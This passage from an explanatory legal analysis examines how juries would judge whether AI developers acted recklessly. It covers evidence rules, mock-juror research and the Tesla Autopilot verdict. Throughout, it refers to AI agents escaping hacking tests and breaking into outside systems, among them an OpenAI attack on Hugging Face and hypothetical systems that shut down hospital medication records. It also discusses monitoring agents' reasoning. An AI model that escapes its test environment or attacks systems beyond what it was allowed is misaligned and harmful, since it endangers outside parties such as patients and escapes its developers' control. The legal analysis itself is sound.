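If OpenAI did break its own policy, that would be useful evidence of a gross deviation, because a company's safety policy shows what its own experts considered sensible when they were not in a hurry. It would not automatically make OpenAI reckless, just as breaking Colorado's skiing law did not make Hall guilty of a crime. Jurors shouldn't give the breach too much weight, or companies will learn to write vaguer policies. There are already signs of that kind of retreat. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a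 nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a criminal trial, this would be an argument from industry custom. The other companies' disclosures partly support it. Anthropic, for example, was still giving some of its internal tests live internet access when it began looking into Claude's behaviour.

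But Pusateri was describing a shared problem, and whether OpenAI's conduct was a gross deviation depends on the precautions each company took against it. If rivals also ran hacking tests with no one reading the agents' reasoning, OpenAI's conduct was normal for the industry, and jurors would have to decide whether the whole industry was being careless. If rivals monitored such tests, their own incidents would help OpenAI very little. To establish which was true, lawyers on either side would want the rivals' testing records more than their press releases.

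The decision on June 27 to let the test continue may be easier to judge. Since the attack, OpenAI has told responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. A prosecutor could argue that any careful company would already have had such a rule. The defence could reply that OpenAI wrote it because of what it learned in July.

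### What later caution proves

All the main developers had reasons to become more careful after July, and some of them did:

- OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run. According to California's complaint, it also paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1.
- In September it shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in safety tests, as Reuters reported that month.
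- Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October.
- OpenAI announced on November 16 that four outside organisations would evaluate its systems.
- On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted this.

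These later steps can't change what anyone knew on July 7. A company's caution in October doesn't excuse recklessness in July, or prove that there was any. A federal rule of evidence, which comes up mostly in civil suits, generally stops lawyers from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, partly because people might otherwise be afraid to make them. Lawyers can still use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. So if OpenAI argued that it could not have monitored its hacking tests, prosecutors might be able to answer that it began requiring such monitoring within weeks.

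The responses would matter much more in a case about a later incident. Suppose an OpenAI agent broke into a bank during a test in December. The defence would argue that the new monitoring, the cancelled release and the outside evaluators led staff to believe the test was safe. The prosecution would say the same steps prove staff knew how dangerous such tests were. Both could be true, so the jury would have to look at the test itself. The defence would be strong if the new monitoring was running and failed in a way nobody expected, but if someone had turned it off to save time, the earlier precautions would make that decision look worse.

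Jurors might suspect a publicity exercise because OpenAI announced its outside evaluators on the day California sued. But companies rarely negotiate four agreements with evaluators in a day, so the work had probably begun earlier. The six-day pause in training could have been a token gesture, or six days might have been enough for the repairs OpenAI had in mind. To decide which, jurors would need to know what staff did in that time.

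OpenAI's cooperation with its victim is also some evidence in its favor. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised its help in investigating the attack. On July 24 an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026), and the company published one about a month later. In its complaint, however, California alleges that OpenAI withheld details from investigators.

### When the chief executive warns of disaster

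The nonprofits' complaint opens with alarming remarks by people who run AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

These remarks would make a strong impression on a jury, but they prove less than they seem to. Amodei's figure is about the whole future of AI, so, like the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, it is very weak evidence of the danger of a particular test.

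Warnings to investors are weaker still. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Companies selling shares have to describe their risks, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. Anthropic may have meant the warning sincerely, but it is poor evidence of what an engineer or executive thought about a test.

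The warnings can also be evidence of care. A leader who talks about the danger, spends heavily on safety and delays a profitable model is acting as a worried person should. If prosecutors could use every public warning as a confession, executives would stop giving them, and the public would know less about the risks.

A warning can help or hurt its author, depending mostly on how specific it was and what the author did next. Altman's remark in 2015 was too vague to be much evidence about a hacking test eleven years later. OpenAI's post in August 2026 described a particular danger in its own tests and listed the safeguards it required. If an executive who had approved that post later allowed a hacking test without those safeguards, the post would be strong evidence that the executive was aware of the danger. If the safeguards were in place but failed, the post would help to show that the company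 had taken the danger seriously.

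## How juries decide whether conduct was reckless

In a criminal trial, the judge decides which of the investigators' findings jurors may hear, often before the trial begins. If prosecutors charged an AI developer that had a long record of incidents, the judge's ruling on which incidents to admit as evidence could affect the verdict as much as any witness's testimony.

### Which incidents the jurors hear about

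Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars prosecutors from using a defendant's other misdeeds to argue that he is the kind of person who does such things, but allows them to use those misdeeds to prove something else, such as what he knew. Most states have a similar rule. A prosecutor could therefore tell jurors that a company's head of testing had read ten reports of escapes and so understood the danger of the next test, but not that the company is careless because its systems escaped ten times and was probably careless again.

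The judge can still exclude the reports under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs their value as evidence. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it might lead jurors to convict for the wrong reason, such as anger about an earlier break-in that isn't part of the charge. Delay could also be a serious problem. If the two sides disputed what happened in each of forty incidents, the jury might spend weeks on events outside the indictment. A judge might allow the five or six most relevant reports and exclude the rest.

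The relevance of an earlier incident depends largely on how similar it is to the one on trial. In civil suits over defective products, plaintiffs who want to introduce evidence of other accidents generally have to show that those accidents were substantially similar to their own. Many judges relax this test when the evidence is used only to show that the company had notice of a danger. Criminal courts don't have a separate test of this kind, but the same logic applies. For example, an incident in which an AI system saved a file in the wrong folder would give people little reason to expect an attack on a hospital.

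When a judge admits evidence of an incident for only one purpose, she can instruct jurors not to use it for any other. This instruction is hard to follow, because jurors who hear about ten escapes have to consider what the manager learned from them without using them to judge his character.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops lawyers from proving fault with repairs made after the harm at issue. It doesn't cover earlier repairs, so in a trial about a sixth escape, the rule would not stop jurors from hearing how the developer repaired its filter after the fifth. Many courts also don't apply the rule to internal investigations, so jurors may see a frank report on what went wrong even if they can't hear about the repair that followed.

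Expert witnesses would have to explain the technical evidence. In federal criminal trials, Rule 704(b) bars them from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The Supreme Court read this rule narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Diaz had driven across the Mexican border with methamphetamine hidden in the car and said she hadn't known it was there. The Court allowed an agent to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. By the same reasoning, a security expert could probably testify that most engineers who read a certain log would have realised that a system was trying to escape, but not that the defendant realised it.

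### What the judge tells them

Judges usually explain the law to jurors with pattern instructions, which are standard wording for the whole state. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reproduces Colorado's. Under these instructions, a crime requires both a voluntary act and a culpable mental state, so proof of the act alone is not enough. A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk that the conduct will cause a certain result or that a certain fact is true.

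Jurors get no definition of "substantial" or "unjustified". The definition of recklessness, unlike that of negligence, doesn't include the words "gross deviation", but the Colorado Supreme Court treated a gross deviation as part of recklessness in the case of Nathan Hall, the skier. Jurors who heard only the standard wording might not know that they had to consider whether the conduct was a gross deviation.

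In *People v. Fay* (California Court of Appeal, 2024), the jury struggled for two days with California's instruction on implied malice. John Fay punched an intoxicated man, Anthony Davis, in the head 14 times after an argument. Davis died from the combination of the blows and the alcohol. Fay said he had wanted to hurt Davis but not to kill him.

In less than two hours, the jurors asked whether "dangerous to human life" in the instruction meant that the act was likely to result in death. The judge replied that they would get no more definitions. The jurors repeatedly split seven to five.

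The judge then let the lawyers address the jurors again. The prosecutor said it was enough that Fay didn't care if someone was "hurt or killed". The jurors asked where that phrase came from, and the judge said "case law decisions". Less than an hour later they convicted Fay of murder.

The appeals court reversed the conviction because the ruling in Marjorie Knoller's case requires that a defendant disregard a danger to life, not just a danger of injury. At least five jurors had apparently changed their votes because of the word "hurt". A prosecutor in a manslaughter trial over an AI system could make a similar mistake by telling jurors it was enough that the manager didn't care whether the system got out.

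The verdict in a serious criminal case must be unanimous. To convict, all the jurors must agree that the prosecution has proved every element, but they can rely on different evidence, such as an email for one juror and a witness for another. If prosecutors argue that either of two decisions was the crime, such as starting a test on Monday or restarting it on Friday, many courts require jurors to agree on which one.

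The need for jurors to agree would make a law based on a count harder to enforce. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that jurors applying a drug law against a "continuing series" of violations had to agree on which violations made up the series. If a new law made it a crime to have ten AI incidents, jurors who agreed that there had been ten, but not on which ten, might have to acquit.

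### Telling recklessness from its neighbours

In 1992 Laurence Severance, Jane Goodman and Elizabeth Loftus gave 46 students at the University of Washington three stories about people who caused harm. In one, someone upset about a lost football game tossed a bottle into the air, and flying glass cut several people. Each story had four versions, in which the person acted intentionally, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The students ranked the versions by how much punishment the person deserved.

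Some students first read the state's pattern instructions, some wrote their own definitions, and the rest did neither. The only distinction they reliably made was between intent and negligence, and reading the legal definitions did not help.

That was a small group of students. Shen and colleagues recruited 1,326 adults from 47 states for a series of experiments and wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man named John. In one set of stories, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them and be injured, but he leaves the planks there because he wants to get on with his carpentry.

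In the most relevant experiment, 201 people matched stories to mental states with the definitions in front of them. Ginther, Shen and colleagues later repeated the task with simpler definitions and 96 new people in *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014). The table shows the percentage of people who gave each answer.

| Answer | Reckless stories, 2011 | Reckless stories, 2014 | Negligent stories, 2011 | Negligent stories, 2014 |
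|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Knowing | 42% | 36% | 5% | 7% |
| Reckless | **40%** | **47%** | 31% | 18% |
| Negligent | 12% | 10% | **48%** | **63%** |
| Blameless | 1% | 1% | 15% | 10% |

In a 2011 study, people who read short stories about someone's conduct recognised recklessness only 40 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 20 percent. Nine criminal law professors sorted 84 percent of all the stories correctly.

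But jurors would do better at a recklessness trial than the 40 percent figure suggests. Most of those who answered wrongly thought John had acted knowingly, and they would still have convicted him of recklessness, because proving knowledge also proves recklessness. Altogether, 87 percent of the answers to the reckless stories were "reckless" or a more culpable mental state.

The results for the negligent stories are more worrying, because 38 percent of the answers were also "reckless" or worse. On a jury of twelve, that would be four or five people ready to convict someone who had never noticed the risk. With the simpler definitions, the share fell to 27 percent, or about three jurors.

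A judge couldn't simply adopt the new wording, though. Ginther and colleagues shortened the definition of recklessness to being aware of a substantial risk that one's conduct will cause the result. They took out "unjustified", so nothing in the instruction would support a developer whose main defence was the value of its research.

The wording of the stories also affected people's answers. When John realised that harm was "very likely", 42 percent correctly called him reckless, compared with 70 percent when he realised there was only "some risk". So if an engineer writes "this will very likely escape", jurors may think the manager who was warned acted knowingly, while "there is some risk" would sound more like recklessness.

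These experiments were easier than a trial in one important way, because every story included what John was thinking. Real jurors have to work that out from emails and testimony. But they have far more evidence and can correct each other's mistakes.

People also rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. With the simpler definitions, the averages were 4.9 for knowing harm, 4.8 for reckless harm and 3.4 for negligent harm. They apparently saw hardly any moral difference between the first two. In experiments in the early 1990s, Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people punished knowing harm more than reckless harm, but their subjects saw all the versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious.

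The same team's later *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) is more optimistic about jurors' ability to apply the Code's categories. But it found that people tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment where the law requires knowledge. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by other researchers about an employer who knew a worker might be electrocuted. Even when the employer thought the chance was only 3 percent, 35 percent of people said he had acted intentionally.

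That could hurt a developer charged under the federal hacking law, which requires intentional access. Some jurors might treat a known risk of a break-in as an intended break-in, even if the judge carefully explained the difference.

A judge can also change the result by mentioning negligence. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, gave 243 people a case about an amateur racing driver who, at more than 100 mph, tried to pass through a gap that was too narrow. Another driver died in the crash. Given only the legal definition of recklessness, 66 percent found him reckless, but the share fell to 48 percent when the instructions also explained how recklessness differs from negligence.

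The participants in this experiment did not deliberate, and either label was a defensible description of the driver. The result still suggests that a defendant in a close case may benefit if jurors hear about a lesser crime of negligence. The jury in Hall's case had that option and convicted him of the lesser crime.

### Judging a risk after the accident

Jurors in almost every recklessness trial know that something went wrong. The defendant had to decide without knowing that it would.

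Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people a videotaped summary of a lawsuit over environmental damage from a railroad accident. A third judged the situation as it looked before the accident and decided whether the railroad should obey an order to stop using a stretch of track declared hazardous. The others learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. The two groups judged the case very differently. Knowing about the accident influenced people slightly less when they were asked to act as jurors than when they gave their opinions as ordinary citizens.

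One weakness is that the two groups answered different questions. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń avoided this in ten experiments with about 2,000 people, published in 2023, by comparing harmful outcomes with neutral ones. After a harmful outcome, people thought the harm had been more probable all along, and so judged the person more negligent and blameworthy. Only some of the methods the researchers tried for reducing this bias worked.

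Warning jurors about hindsight bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people judged a city's decision not to take a precaution against flooding. Those who knew that a flood had followed judged the city much more harshly than those who didn't, and instructions designed to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

In the railroad experiment, it didn't matter whether the accident caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage. Injuries may be different. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021), a research review, describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered how severe an injury was when deciding whether the defendant was liable at all. An AI developer might therefore gain little by showing that a break-in cost little to clean up, but could fare much worse with a jury if a patient died.

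### When a company has put a price on the risk

In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which mock jurors judged car makers that had decided against a safety improvement. Jurors tended to punish a company more if it had first compared the improvement's cost with the deaths and injuries it would prevent, although the law of recklessness asks people to weigh costs against risks in roughly this way. A company that put a higher value on a human life tended to face a larger award, perhaps because jurors used its figure as a starting point.

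If real jurors react this way, lawyers' advice to record risk decisions could backfire, because jurors might see a developer that analysed the danger as heartless and one that never did as forgetful.

Before the railroad experiment, the same researchers showed videotapes of four civil cases to 121 six-person mock juries in the Denver area and instructed them on the difference between negligence and recklessness. Judges had decided that none of the four cases deserved punitive damages, but most of the juries thought they did. One reason was that jurors did not work through all the conditions the law required.

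Exxon paid for much of this research, which is a good reason to be careful with it. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, notes that the company cited the findings in its own litigation while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In 2008, the Supreme Court cut the award heavily but declined to rely on the research because Exxon had helped fund it.

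Vidmar, a law professor at Duke University, also objects that the mock trials were very short, left out arguments a real defendant would make, and gave jurors information that favoured the plaintiff. He argues that the researchers ignored evidence from real courts, where punitive damages are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 such awards a year from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7 percent of them were in product liability cases.

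*Punitive Damages* (2002), the book Vidmar was criticising, says the researchers tested thousands of people and hundreds of mock juries under realistic conditions, but concedes that their findings do not point directly to particular reforms. Vidmar invited the researchers to respond to a draft of his article, and Viscusi corrected its description of one of his earlier publications. Vidmar is not neutral either, since he helped draft a Supreme Court brief against their conclusions, but he accepts that experiments like these can be useful.

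A study's funding doesn't make its findings wrong. The hindsight finding is fairly reliable because researchers outside this group have reached the same result using different methods. Viscusi's finding about companies that analyse risks is less certain, and in a real trial the defendant could call witnesses to explain why the analysis was sensible.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which mock jurors decide whether an AI developer was reckless. The nearest work concerns self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the driver. But in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners predicts that jurors may think an AI system's unexpected behaviour was foreseeable and treat it as evidence of poor safeguards. This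 is a practitioner's forecast rather than an experimental result, but it fits the research on hindsight.

### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

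In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 percent. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

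Florida law allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives, safety or rights. The plaintiff must prove either one by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and make money.

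The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead drivers. Jurors also saw internal Tesla evidence, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. Tesla tried to exclude evidence of other Autopilot accidents because it said they were not similar enough to this one, but the judge disagreed, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. The judge also criticised the plaintiffs for taking some statements out of context.

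Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. McGee had admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him and had settled separately with the victims. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially since the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

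James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is running the criminal investigation of OpenAI, has also filed arguments in the appeal. Electrek writes that his arguments overlap with a failed state bill that would have allowed punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems only in narrow circumstances.

The verdict shows that jurors can be very angry with a company even when they think somebody else was mostly to blame. But it doesn't show that a criminal jury would have convicted Tesla. The civil jurors did not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and "indifference" may not require that anyone at Tesla knew of the danger. The civil jurors could also give Tesla a third of the blame, whereas a criminal jury has to convict or acquit on each charge.

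An individual defendant in a criminal trial can also refuse to testify without the jury holding it against her, while civil jurors may draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. A criminal case goes ahead only if a prosecutor decides it is worth bringing, but a plaintiff can sue without anyone's permission. An AI developer that lost a suit over a break-in might therefore never be charged, and one that was acquitted could still be sued.

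### Two developers on trial

Two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, each tested a system's ability to hack. Each system escaped and shut down a hospital's medication records. In both cases, a patient died because doctors could not see which drugs she was allergic to. Prosecutors charged the manager at each company who approved the test with reckless manslaughter, in a state that uses Colorado's jury instruction.

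Alder had 40 minor incidents in the year before the death. In 34 of them the system broke a rule inside Alder's own network, and in six it contacted an outside computer without doing damage. Each time, staff paused testing, investigated, repaired the fault and checked the repair. The system that reached the hospital used a firewall flaw that nobody had known about.

Birch had no earlier incidents. The day before its test, an engineer wrote to the manager that the test machines still had an old maintenance link to the hospital. She warned that the system could shut down the medication records and that a patient could die. Removing the link would take two days. The manager replied, "Understood, but we can't move the date."

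At Alder's trial, the judge might let prosecutors mention only the six incidents that involved outside computers. But the defence might want jurors to hear about all forty, because the manager's best evidence is that she stopped testing after each one. Birch's manager has no earlier incidents to exclude, but he would struggle to keep out the engineer's email, since prosecutors could use it to show that he received a warning, whether or not the engineer was right about the danger.

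| What the jurors must consider | Alder's manager | Birch's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manager know of a risk to life? | She knew of one but thought it was tiny | He read a specific warning and replied to it |
| Was the risk substantial? | Experts disagree | Probably, if the link worked as the engineer described |
| Was it unjustified? | The next safeguard would have cost millions | A two-day delay would have removed it |
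| Was ignoring it a gross deviation? | She responded to every incident | He overruled the warning to keep a date |

If the jurors follow the instruction, they should acquit Alder's manager, and they could well convict Birch's. A count of incidents would give the opposite result, since Alder has 41 and Birch has one.

Birch's manager still has a possible defence. Perhaps the same engineer had sent three false alarms that month, and a colleague had told the manager that the link was already dead. If jurors think he may honestly have believed the link was dead, they should not convict him of recklessness, though they might convict him of negligent homicide if that charge is available.

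Hindsight is more likely to bias the jury against Alder's manager. Birch's jurors can tell from an email written before the accident that the risk already looked serious. Alder's jurors know that a patient died, so the forty incidents may now seem to have been leading to her death, even though the manager saw them as small faults that her staff had repaired.

Alder's written risk analysis could hurt her case with the jury. Suppose she estimated that each test had a one in 10,000 chance of shutting down an outside system, and that the average harm if that happened, including deaths, would be $10 million. With 200 tests a year, the expected harm was $200,000 a year. A fully sealed test site would have removed the risk but cost $3 million a year, so she decided against it. On those figures the decision was reasonable. But the prosecutor would tell the jury that Alder had worked out what a patient's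 life was worth and decided that saving it cost too much.

Jurors may also doubt the one-in-10,000 figure, with good reason. Suppose they initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100. Over 200 tests, the chance of at least one shutdown is about 2 percent at the lower figure and about 87 percent at the higher one. If a shutdown occurred within those 200 tests, jurors should then be about 98 percent sure that the higher figure was right.

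That is sound reasoning about the size of the risk, but jurors cannot learn from it what the manager believed. They would have to accept that her estimate was badly wrong and still ask whether she knew that when she approved the test. The experiments on hindsight suggest that many people would find this hard.

Technical evidence could make the jury's task harder. Suppose the logs from Alder's earlier tests contain a few lines that show the system probing the firewall. The prosecution's expert says most security engineers would have understood them. The defence's expert replies that they were five lines among two million. Jurors who can't tell which expert is right may fall back on something they understand, such as the number 40. At Birch the most important evidence is an email in plain English, so the experts have less to argue about.

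Alder's lawyer should ask the judge to explain how recklessness differs from negligence, even if that gives jurors a lesser crime to convict her of. Mott and Solomon's results suggest the explanation alone could change some votes. Some jurors would probably still want to hold somebody responsible for the patient's death, and a negligence charge would let them do so without finding that Alder's manager knew how dangerous the test was.
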